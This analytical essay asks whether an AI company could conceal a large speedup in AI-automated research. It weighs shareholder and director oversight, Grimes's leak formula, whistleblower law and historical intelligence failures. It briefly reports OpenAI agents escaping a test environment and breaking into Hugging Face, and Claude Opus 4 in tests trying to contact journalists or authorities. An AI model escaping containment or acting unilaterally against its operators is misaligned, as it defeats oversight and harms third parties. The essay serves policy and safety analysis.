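Anthropic could cover even the last case for two years out of the $237 billion. This estimate is crude, because some of the other costs are payments to staff in shares, which use no cash, while commitments may be higher in the second year than in the first. But a company with this much money can go a year or two without having to impress investors, which is long enough for the kind of concealed doubling that looks commercially feasible.

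The argument would have been much weaker a few years ago. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs fell from more than ten times its revenue in 2023 to 1.6 times in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. In 2023 the company could not have survived for long without new investment, and better models were the best way to attract it.

Competition is the main weakness in the argument today, since customers may leave an older model for a cheap rival. Investors would also notice if sales stalled, because the quarterly accounts would show it. At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting staff options and shares, or some 22 times its annual revenue. Buyers pay that much because they expect rapid growth, so stalled sales would probably make the share price fall sharply. Shareholders would then demand an explanation, and management could not legally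 give a false one. But it could decline to discuss unreleased models, and outsiders could not easily tell from a stalled product whether the research behind it had slowed down or sped up.

### What shareholders can demand

Congress could have ended the Manhattan Project by refusing to fund it, if enough members had known about it. Anthropic's new shareholders know roughly what the company spends, but they can't withdraw the money they have already invested. If they sell their shares to someone else, the company keeps its cash.

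Investors can't outvote Anthropic's management either. The Tech Portal reports that the seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to guard the company's public mission, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders with a proper purpose can inspect some company records. A 2025 change to the law limited this mostly to formal papers such as board minutes, so a shareholder is unlikely to see test scores for internal models. The outside auditors check the financial statements and have no duty to measure research.

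Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus, written for the public. Existing prospectuses are meant to help people decide whether to buy shares, but many people who might want to know about a hidden acceleration aren't planning to invest.

Directors can find out much more than shareholders can. Delaware law lets them examine almost any company record that bears on their duties, including internal estimates of research speed. A director elected by the Trust could ask for the data METR saw, including what Anthropic removed before publication. But directors have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so what they learn does not usually leave the board.

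## Closed sites and mobile researchers

A company's directors know how fast its models are improving, but so do its researchers, who are far more numerous. The Manhattan Project, the usual example given to show that such a large group could keep quiet, differed in that most of its workers didn't know what they were making and the government had powers over them that no AI company has over its staff. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and the American public learned of the bomb only when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima in August 1945.

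### How the Army kept its workers quiet

Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the figure of 125,000 for the Manhattan Project's workforce covers only contractors' employees and leaves out several thousand soldiers. Conditions were so bad that workers kept leaving, and about 500,000 people worked on the project at some point. Roughly two-thirds of the labor went into construction. Ord cites an estimate that only 6,000 to 10,000 of the staff were scientists.

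The Army put its main sites in isolated places: Los Alamos in New Mexico for bomb design, Oak Ridge in Tennessee for uranium, and Hanford in Washington State for plutonium. Residents of Oak Ridge lived behind a fence with guarded gates. At Los Alamos, all mail went through one post office box in Santa Fe, censors read the letters, and scientists needed permission to travel. In June 1943 the federal Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, and nearly all complied.

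Compartmentalization, which means telling workers only what they need to know for their own tasks, also did much to keep the work secret. At Oak Ridge, young women, most of them just out of high school, watched meters and turned knobs to keep the needles in range. Nobody told them that their machines were separating uranium. Los Alamos was a partial exception because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where the scientists discussed the whole design.

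Workers who talked risked prosecution under the Espionage Act, which allowed long prison sentences and, in wartime, death for passing secrets to an enemy. Men who quit could lose their exemption from the draft. Many workers also had relatives fighting in the war and believed that silence would help end it.

Local people can know a secret without it spreading if the state controls who talks to whom. Ord recounts that the Soviet project kept its main laboratory in Moscow, where the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his first visit and asked some children for directions. One of them told him the atomic bomb was being made on the other side of the fence. Few foreigners could move around wartime Moscow freely enough to have such a conversation.

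### Researchers who change employers

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected secrecy to weaken when the war ended and the scientists dispersed. He therefore commissioned a public account of the work, the Smyth Report, which came out on 12 August 1945. Ord explains that Groves, by releasing much of what the scientists knew, could make clear what was still secret and threaten to prosecute anyone who disclosed it.

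AI companies constantly face this kind of dispersal. Several leading ones are based in California, where almost all non-compete clauses are void, so a researcher can leave one company and immediately join its closest rival. In London, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing researchers from joining rivals for up to a year. Quantitative trading firms, which Aschenbrenner cites as private companies that keep secrets well, often pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for a similar period, but California courts generally won't enforce such a ban.

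Researchers often use this freedom. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired a group from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left OpenAI to help found a rival, Thinking Machines, and returned in January 2026. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and then became chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Even at Anthropic, then, about one recruit in ten leaves each year. If 200 people knew about a hidden speedup, about 20 would leave within a year at that rate, though access to the best models might persuade more of them to stay.

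The Manhattan Project had far higher turnover than AI companies do, so mobility alone doesn't explain the difference in secrecy. A construction worker who quit Oak Ridge could not have told his next employer how to make a bomb, or even that anyone was making one. An AI researcher who changes jobs knows how well the old company's unreleased models work and which of its recent ideas succeeded.

Trade-secret law limits what researchers can take with them. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files while preparing to move to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the next month. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the first version of the complaint against OpenAI because it included too little about OpenAI's own conduct, but allowed xAI to file another. Such cases are easier to win against someone who copied files than against someone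 who only remembers that progress had become twice as fast. A company that sued over a hidden speedup would also have to disclose something about it to a court.

Researchers who change jobs carry information mainly to competitors. The public may hear nothing, because the new employer also prefers to keep the information secret.

### The arithmetic of leaks

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) proposed a formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* for the chance that someone on the inside gives a secret away:

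L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

N is the number of people who know the secret, t is the time in years, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that none of them exposes it in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this last chance as a yearly rate of exposure, and the exponential converts the rate into a probability over t years.

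Grimes also applied the formula to groups that shrink as members die. In his original curves, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. He fixed this in his *Correction* (2016) by adding up the changing rate year by year. The formula for a group of constant size didn't change.

| Who knows the secret | N | p | Chance of exposure in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
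| All Manhattan Project workers at the peak | 125,000 | 0.00000409 | 33% |
| Only 5,000 of those workers | 5,000 | 0.00000409 | 2% |
| A small group at an AI company | 50 | 0.01 | 33% |
| The same group, if each member is more discreet | 50 | 0.000245 | 1% |

The 0.01 and the 5,000 are only illustrative. Fifty people are as likely to expose a secret as 125,000 if each of the fifty is about 2,400 times as likely to talk.

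Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least one-half by the time each secret became public. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, although far fewer knew about the program, and so got a very low p of 0.00000409. The FBI case gave 0.000245, which is 60 times as high.

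These estimates are based only on secrets that came out, and the true number of insiders is uncertain in all three cases. A critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the values "completely unsupportable". The formula also limits the yearly rate to 1, however many people know a secret, so the chance of exposure in the first year can't exceed 63%. If insiders act independently, the chance that at least one talks within a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 40% in both of the 33% cases. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* later applied the same yearly rate to COVID-19, so it has the same 63% limit.

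The model therefore can't predict whether an AI company's secret will last, but it illustrates how compartmentalization works. The formula would give a 70% chance of exposure within three years if all 125,000 workers had known about the bomb, and 6% if 5,000 had known. Grimes thinks secrets last mainly because few people know them, and less because those people are unusually discreet.

p depends on what people gain or lose by talking. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if defectors risk little and gain a lot. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* uses this idea to ask when we should expect a secret to come out. A Manhattan Project scientist who talked risked prison and might have helped Germany. An AI researcher who talks risks being fired, being sued and perhaps losing valuable shares, but may quickly find another well-paid job. These differences suggest that p is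 higher for the AI researcher, though nobody has measured it.

### Leaks that people believe

Grimes's formula treats any leak as the end of the secret, but a leak matters only if the right people notice it and believe it. The Army's security officers handled more than 1,500 leaks of classified information about the Manhattan Project. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* described a closed town near Santa Fe directed by Oppenheimer and repeated a rumor that he was working on explosives. Other newspapers did not pursue the story, and Germany and Japan apparently missed it.

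Leaks about AI acceleration are hard to believe for a different reason. They sound like advertising. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has secretly doubled its rate of progress, and then an employee posts that progress inside the company is astonishing. If such a post would appear in 80% of cases where the rate had doubled and 40% of cases where it hadn't, the outsider should raise the estimate only to 18%. Internal test results are harder to obtain and to fake. If real results would leak in 40% of cases where the rate had doubled, and forged ones would appear in 2% of cases where it hadn't, seeing such results should raise the estimate from 10% to 69%.

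The reaction to METR's report on Anthropic fits this pattern. Zvi complains that many readers changed their minds only when METR published, even though people inside the AI companies had been warning publicly about fast progress. Those readers had some reason to wait, because Anthropic's employees own shares that rise in value when people believe its models are improving quickly. METR, by contrast, had examined the company's data and was free to publish its main conclusions.

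More than two dozen people talked to Axios for its November report on unreleased models, so staff at Anthropic and OpenAI do leak. But their account has no test scores or dates, so people who already believed in a large speedup would take it as confirmation, and skeptics could still attribute it to excitement or fear.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" disclosed

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported the next day, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signers included senior executives. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* emphasizes that the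 statement did not call for a pause and that the signers disagreed about what should happen next.

The statement disclosed that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and it said that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It did not include a rate of progress, test scores or information about any unreleased model, and it did not accuse any company of hiding anything.

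OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so it is little evidence of whether employees would reveal something their employer wanted to hide. A week earlier, OpenAI had made a more specific disclosure, that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Sam Altman, the incident forced the company to pause its training.

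A few signers came closer to describing the pace of research in their personal comments, which Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. His colleague Micah Carroll expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly raise the stakes of misuse. These remarks suggest that research at OpenAI was going well, but they aren't enough to calculate a rate. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, asked for more transparency about the pace of progress and about how companies use their models internally.

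The list of signers also shows how cautious employees are. A copy made on the day of publication, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, of which 267, nearly a quarter, are anonymous, even though two of the largest employers supported the public statement. The anonymous signers may have had private reasons, but a letter exposing a company's secret would probably attract fewer named signers. Zvi quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

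More than a thousand people from rival companies signed the same text, most of them by name. AI researchers know one another across companies, whereas the Army's security rules were meant to prevent this kind of contact even between departments of the same project.

### What whistleblower law protects

An employee who wanted to reveal that their company was secretly improving its models twice as fast as before would get limited help from the law. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or dangers, and such a speedup does not necessarily break any rule. Confidentiality agreements can be another obstacle. In a 2024 letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that broad agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling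 for whistle-blower protections*.

California responded to some of these concerns with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

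A researcher who trains models and has no safety duties may fall outside this protection. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities, but the researcher would still need to suspect a violation.

False statements by the company would strengthen the employee's position. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their published safety framework. If that framework included a threshold for AI-driven acceleration and the company falsely denied reaching it, an employee could report a violation. Federal law also protects employees who report suspected securities fraud to the SEC, such as a prospectus that denied a known speedup.

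These protections apply mainly to reports made to officials. Federal trade-secret law, for example, gives immunity to someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect someone who gives internal test scores to a newspaper. An employee can therefore legally inform the government while the public remains unaware.

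### Fewer people to keep quiet

The arguments so far assume that many people have to know about the speedup. A company whose AI systems did most of its research might need only a small human staff, and the systems do not have job offers or friends at rival companies. With p at 0.001, reducing the number of people who know from 500 to 50 would lower the chance of exposure in one year from about 33% to 5%.

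The arithmetic in this argument is sound, but p may not stay the same when N falls. Each remaining person would know more, and the researchers who lost their old work would notice that something had changed. AI systems could also leak information. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4, when told in tests to act boldly, sometimes tried to alert journalists or the authorities to apparent fraud.

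METR's findings suggest that Anthropic was still far from this situation in October 2026. Infobae reports that METR was told research was advancing mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said METR had also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Human researchers therefore still had to understand the work that AI was speeding up.

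Many other employees could see the results, because Anthropic let most of its staff use its internal models. The company had 5,567 employees in July, by the LinkedIn count that Zvi quotes, so at least 2,800 people could compare an unreleased model with the public ones. In October, staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain, according to The Indian Express, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

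For a group of 2,800, Grimes's formula gives a 1% chance of exposure within a year with the PRISM value of p and a 39% chance with the FBI value. The range is too wide to be conclusive, but it shows that a company with this many informed employees can't rely on how few they are to keep its secret.

The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic could then do more of its research with fewer informed people. But it would have to stop giving its newest models to most of its staff, and thousands of employees used to getting them would want to know why.

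## Errors in estimates of rivals' secret programs

If nobody inside a company talks, its rivals and its government have to estimate what it is doing from partial evidence. States have estimated each other's weapons this way since the Second World War, and some of their estimates were badly wrong.

| Program | What outsiders estimated | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | June 1942: bombs could fall on the Allies in 1943 | A modest research effort with no plan to produce a bomb during the war |
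| Soviet atomic bomb | August 1949: first bomb most likely in mid-1953 | First test on 29 August 1949 |
| Soviet long-range missiles | 1958: several hundred by 1960 or 1961 | About four ready to fire in 1961 |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1990: a bomb five to ten years away | A large enrichment program that outsiders had missed |
| Iraqi weapons | October 2002: stocks of chemical and biological weapons, and a revived nuclear program | No stocks, and a nuclear program that had ended in 1991 |

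The cases in the table are famous because the estimates failed, so they can't show how often analysts get such estimates wrong. Some other estimates were good. For example, Charles Reeves was off by only about 10% on the power supply of the Soviet enrichment plant, and British intelligence had correctly concluded by the end of 1943 that the German bomb project was making no significant progress. The table does show that analysts err in both directions, and the records often show why.

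### The Soviet bomb

In October 1946, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which was responsible for predicting the first Soviet bomb, had very little evidence and expected one between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) finds that the office's later revisions became more precise and less accurate. By December 1947 the office doubted that there would be a bomb before 1953. Its mid-1948 estimate, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. A report of 24 August 1949 repeated both dates five days before the Soviet test. The test came about 14 months after the mid-1948 estimate, which had put the most probable date about five years away.

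The uranium supply was the main reason. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while some Soviet ore contained as little as 1 or 2%. From prewar geological surveys, the analysts calculated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide available and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve.

The calcium shipments from Bitterfeld in East Germany pointed to a much larger Soviet program. By January 1947 the plant was sending 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. An informant supplied shipping papers, and wartime aerial photographs supported his production figures. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium seemed to be for two large reactors. But they had estimated that the Soviets had too little ore for a project of that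 size, so they kept that estimate and discounted the calcium. Soviet miners were already working poorer deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

The American project was a better timetable for the Soviet one than Steury suggests. He also blames the analysts for using it, since the Soviet Union had spies, captured German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. The Americans took 31 months to get from their first reactor, in December 1942, to their first test. The June 1947 report assumed that the Soviet project had, at best, just reached the first-reactor stage, and added the same interval to get January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a bomb. The first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and the test came 32 months later. The analysts' starting date was half a year too late, and their belief about ore then led them to expect a bomb much later than the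 limit.

The office also gave the Soviet bomb little attention. None of its roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the subject, though senior officials such as Lewis Strauss feared what Burr calls an "atomic Pearl Harbor".

### Assuming that a rival will do what you would do

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bomb was due. He had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German physicists were as good as American ones and would also choose to build a bomb.

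German physicists knew that a bomb was possible in principle, though Ord thinks they may never have considered the fast-neutron reaction that a uranium bomb needs. But that same month, the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort because it would take too long to affect the war and would use workers and materials that the army needed. Compton was roughly right about what the Germans could have attempted, but wrong about what they chose to do. Steury repeats the overestimate, writing that Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, was close to building a bomb when the Americans captured him. American investigators in Germany found that he didn't even have a working reactor.

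The same habit produced an underestimate of Iraq's program. At Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project had separated uranium with calutrons, machines that used huge electromagnets. Ord describes them as the project's most expensive method for the amount of separation achieved, and the United States stopped using them to separate uranium soon after World War II. American analysts in the 1980s therefore watched for Iraq to buy centrifuges, the modern method, and did not expect anyone to go back to calutrons. In the summer of 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors learned with a defector's help that Iraq had done so.

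### Reasons to assume the worst

Compton's warning also served his own laboratory, because he was asking for a faster American program. His fear seems to have been sincere, but he had little reason to look for evidence against it.

The missile gap shows the effect of such interests more clearly, because several agencies with access to much the same evidence made different estimates of the Soviet missile force. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite in 1957, American officials feared that it would soon have enough missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In August 1960 the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, expected about 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. The CIA expected about 150. The Army and the Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected about 50. Nikita Khrushchev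 encouraged the high figures by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

Caution can have the same effect as self-interest. In January 1944 General Groves told the British that he agreed a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but could not accept this as final while any real doubt remained. It was reasonable to keep preparing for a German bomb, since missing one would have been far worse than preparing unnecessarily. But because the policy reflected which mistake Groves wanted to avoid, anyone who knew only the policy would have thought a German bomb more probable than he did.

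### Correcting for the last mistake

The discovery of the Iraqi calutrons embarrassed the intelligence agencies, and in 2002 many analysts were determined not to miss a hidden program again. Iraq had secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without keeping full records, so it could not prove that they were gone. Analysts took the gaps in its account as a sign of concealment. When they found little evidence of current weapons, many attributed this to Iraq's skill at hiding them, so a lack of evidence could not have changed their minds.

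American estimates of Soviet strength had also swung from too low to too high. Intelligence agencies first underestimated the speed of the Soviet bomb project. They then expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers in the mid-1950s, when there were about 30 of the model that worried them most, and later expected hundreds of missiles.

A bad surprise doesn't always make analysts more alarmed, though. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, and the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* says the timing shocked the United States a second time, coming only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test. That short gap makes the Soviet program look closer to the American one than it was, because the Soviet device worked on a simpler and weaker principle. The Soviet Union didn't test a bomb of the American type until November 1955.

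### Photographs that settled the missile gap

The American CORONA satellite first returned film from orbit in August 1960. That one mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights had. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was so big that it had to travel by rail, which let analysts search for launch sites along the railways. In September 1961 analysts cut the national estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Even this was too high, since the only operational base, at Plesetsk in the north, had four missiles, while the United States had about 40.

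People were persuaded mostly because clear photographs showed no missile bases in places where they would have had to be. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance of a base in some region, and good photographs would reveal a base nine times out of ten. If the photographs show nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. Before CORONA, failing to find bases was very weak evidence that there were none, because American cameras had covered so little of the Soviet Union.

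New evidence also corrected the estimate of Germany's program. Groves sent a team of scientists and intelligence officers into Europe behind the advancing armies. By November 1944 the team's scientific leader had concluded from captured papers and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves was not fully convinced until the following spring, when his people captured the German scientists and their uranium.

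Inspectors assessed Iraq correctly before the 2003 invasion. They returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. The invasion began within two weeks. Governments that had already decided Iraq was hiding its weapons could interpret the inspectors' finding as evidence of further concealment.

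### What a company's silence is worth

Someone who suspects an AI company of hiding a research speedup faces a milder version of the problem with Iraq's missing evidence. If the company publishes nothing about how fast its research is going, an outsider has to decide whether that is a reason to be more suspicious.

Suppose the outsider starts with a 10% chance that the company has a concealed speedup. A company with something to hide would say nothing 90% of the time. But a company without a speedup might say nothing 60% of the time, because it regards such figures as trade secrets or hasn't measured them. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

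P(speedup | silence) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

A company's silence raises the probability that it has a secret program from 10% to 14%, which is hardly worth acting on. The size of the increase depends mainly on how often companies without secret programs stay silent. When Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from foreign journals, such silence was very unlikely without a secret program. If we set the chance of silence without a program at 2% and leave the other numbers unchanged, the probability of a secret program rises from 10% to 83%.

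An outsider also has little reason to grow more suspicious with each month of silence from the company. A firm with a policy of secrecy will be silent in March for the same reason it was silent in February, so the second month adds almost no information.

If every company published a verified figure for its research speed each quarter, a missing report would be unusual. For example, if innocent companies failed to report only 5% of the time and companies with a speedup failed to report 90% of the time, a missing report would raise the probability that a company has a speedup from 10% to 67%. But outsiders now have little evidence of this kind. Toner and colleagues found that public evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies, and that the first transparency laws for advanced AI don't focus on it.

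### Errors about the speed of AI research

CORONA's satellite photographs could settle the missile gap because everyone agreed on what a missile was and how to count missiles. Analysts estimating the rate of AI research have no comparable object to count. The closest equivalent to a clear photograph has been METR's access to Anthropic's internal data, and even that left a wide range of possible rates. Toner and colleagues expected this difficulty. The experts at their workshop disagreed about how AI research works, and the report warns that new data may not settle the disagreement because each side can fit the data to its own assumptions.

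Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what AI models would soon be able to do. In August 2021, forecasters commissioned by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best model would score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. The best model scored 50%. Predictions about the speed of research have also been too cautious, including those that METR's team and Ryan Greenblatt made before the Anthropic study.

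The most striking underestimate came from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts were among the boldest in the field. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the group calculates from METR's report that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 was less than 4% under the group's most aggressive model. The speedup also came five months earlier than in the group's own scenario.

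In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of a large speedup before AI could fully automate research. Waiting for full automation before worrying is a little like the earlier error of analysts who watched Iraq for centrifuges. The company's published figures could also mislead. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

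Public data did show an earlier speedup, but it had a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to each of four capability measures and checked which curve best predicted results left out of the fit. In April it reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. An outsider could therefore have correctly concluded that progress had sped up but still missed how much AI was contributing.

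Errors in the other direction, where AI progressed more slowly than predicted, are just as easy to find. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, hospitals were still hiring them. In March 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 90% of its own code in September 2026, a year after the end of his range, but most other companies had not reached that level.

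Rumors have also overstated secret work. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a discovery, known as Q*, that they thought could threaten humanity. Nothing so dramatic followed, but the same work apparently led to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released ten months later. In January 2025 rumors spread online that OpenAI had secretly built human-level AI. Sam Altman replied that it had not, and told people to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

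The forecasters who underestimated the speedup at Anthropic may now overcorrect. Lifland and colleagues all expect that in 2027 companies will probably have AIs so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters say METR's report influenced them most.

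Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be combines METR's central estimate of a doubling with its guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase. If the true speedup were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, the same 80% would put AI's contribution at only 1.2 times. At the high end, 3 times, it would be 2.1. The forecasters have other reasons, including several simple extrapolations that point to 2027 or 2028. But some of these rely on Anthropic's own ratings of its automation or on what its staff say about their productivity, so they can share the same errors. The forecasters also published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that their modeling may contain mistakes.

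States estimating enemy weapons usually had stronger incentives to overestimate than to underestimate. With AI companies, the incentives are mixed. A company raising money benefits if investors think its research is speeding up, but it may prefer regulators to think the opposite. Safety researchers who want a pause may find a fast rate easier to believe, while people who have heard many failed predictions may be more inclined to doubt it. Because these biases run in different directions, moving every estimate up or down would not correct for all of them.

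### Races against rivals who were not racing

In 1942, Germany chose not to build a bomb, while the United States was expanding its project from research to production. The fear of a German bomb had persuaded many of the scientists to take part, and it took years to fade. In February 1944, Henry Stimson told leaders in Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he spoke of the race in the past tense, but the project did not slow. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos after learning there was no German bomb to deter.

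The missile gap had a similar effect. The United States rushed to build long-range missiles to match a Soviet force that barely existed, because the Soviet leadership had decided in 1958 not to deploy its clumsy first missile in large numbers. The United States learned the truth in 1961 but kept the extra missiles it had ordered. In both cases, the mistaken belief lasted long enough to create large programs that continued after it was corrected.

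An AI company or government could insist on reliable information about whether a rival is racing, and how much progress it has made, before cutting safety testing to keep up. The information has to be verified, because competitors may not believe a simple announcement. In 1969 President Nixon publicly ended the American biological weapons program, and he meant it, but Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating. This was one reason for the enormous secret Soviet program that included Biopreparat.

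But verified information can also start a race if a rival is not already worried enough to rush. Suppose company B will rush by cutting its safety testing if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that company A has secretly doubled its research speed. If B thinks the chance is 30%, it will rush whether or not A has done so. If B can check, it will rush only when the speedup is real, which happens 30% of the time if B's estimate is well calibrated, so disclosure prevents most of the rushing. Now suppose B thinks the chance is 14%, as in the example about silence. B will not rush without more information, but if it can check, it will rush 14% of the time, again assuming its estimate is well calibrated.

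Accurate information also led the United States to escalate. Once officials were sure that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, pressure grew for a much more powerful weapon, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. Correcting the mistaken belief in a missile gap had a downside too. In October 1961 the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States was far ahead. This exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and many historians count the Soviet Union's weakness in missiles among his reasons for placing missiles in Cuba the next year.

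A published rate could likewise lead an AI company's rivals to spend more on automating their own research, even if it does not reveal the method. Lifland and colleagues saw METR's report as a reason for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. It is too early to know whether rival companies saw it as a reason to speed up. A company can speed up on its own, but it gains little safety by slowing down unless the others do too.

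## How secret technical leads were lost

A rival can catch up with a company that hides a speedup in its AI development, even if the rival doesn't know how fast the company is progressing or that it is ahead. The rival can steal the company's work, make the same discovery independently, pursue that discovery after hearing that it is possible, or study the product once the company releases it.

| Advance | Achieved in secret | Matched by outsiders | Lead | How outsiders caught up |
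|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb (United States) | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | Theft, and proof that a bomb was possible |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb (United States) | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years | Mostly their own discovery, spurred by American tests |
| Idea of public-key cryptography (GCHQ) | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | Independent discovery |
| Working public-key encryption (GCHQ) | 1973 | 1977 | 3 to 4 years | Independent discovery, once the idea was public |
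| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM) | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years | Independent discovery |

Like the other famous cases, these are not a random sample, so their average means little. In the cryptographic cases, the secret also lasted longer than the lead. IBM's knowledge became public only in 1994 and GCHQ's in 1997.

### The two bombs

The first Soviet atomic bomb was largely a copy of the American plutonium bomb, based on designs that spies had supplied. Ord cites a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, which implies that the American lead would otherwise have lasted five or six years. He also finds that key ideas leaked from the American and British programs between two months and two years after each breakthrough, so the United States had a much shorter lead in knowledge than in bombs.

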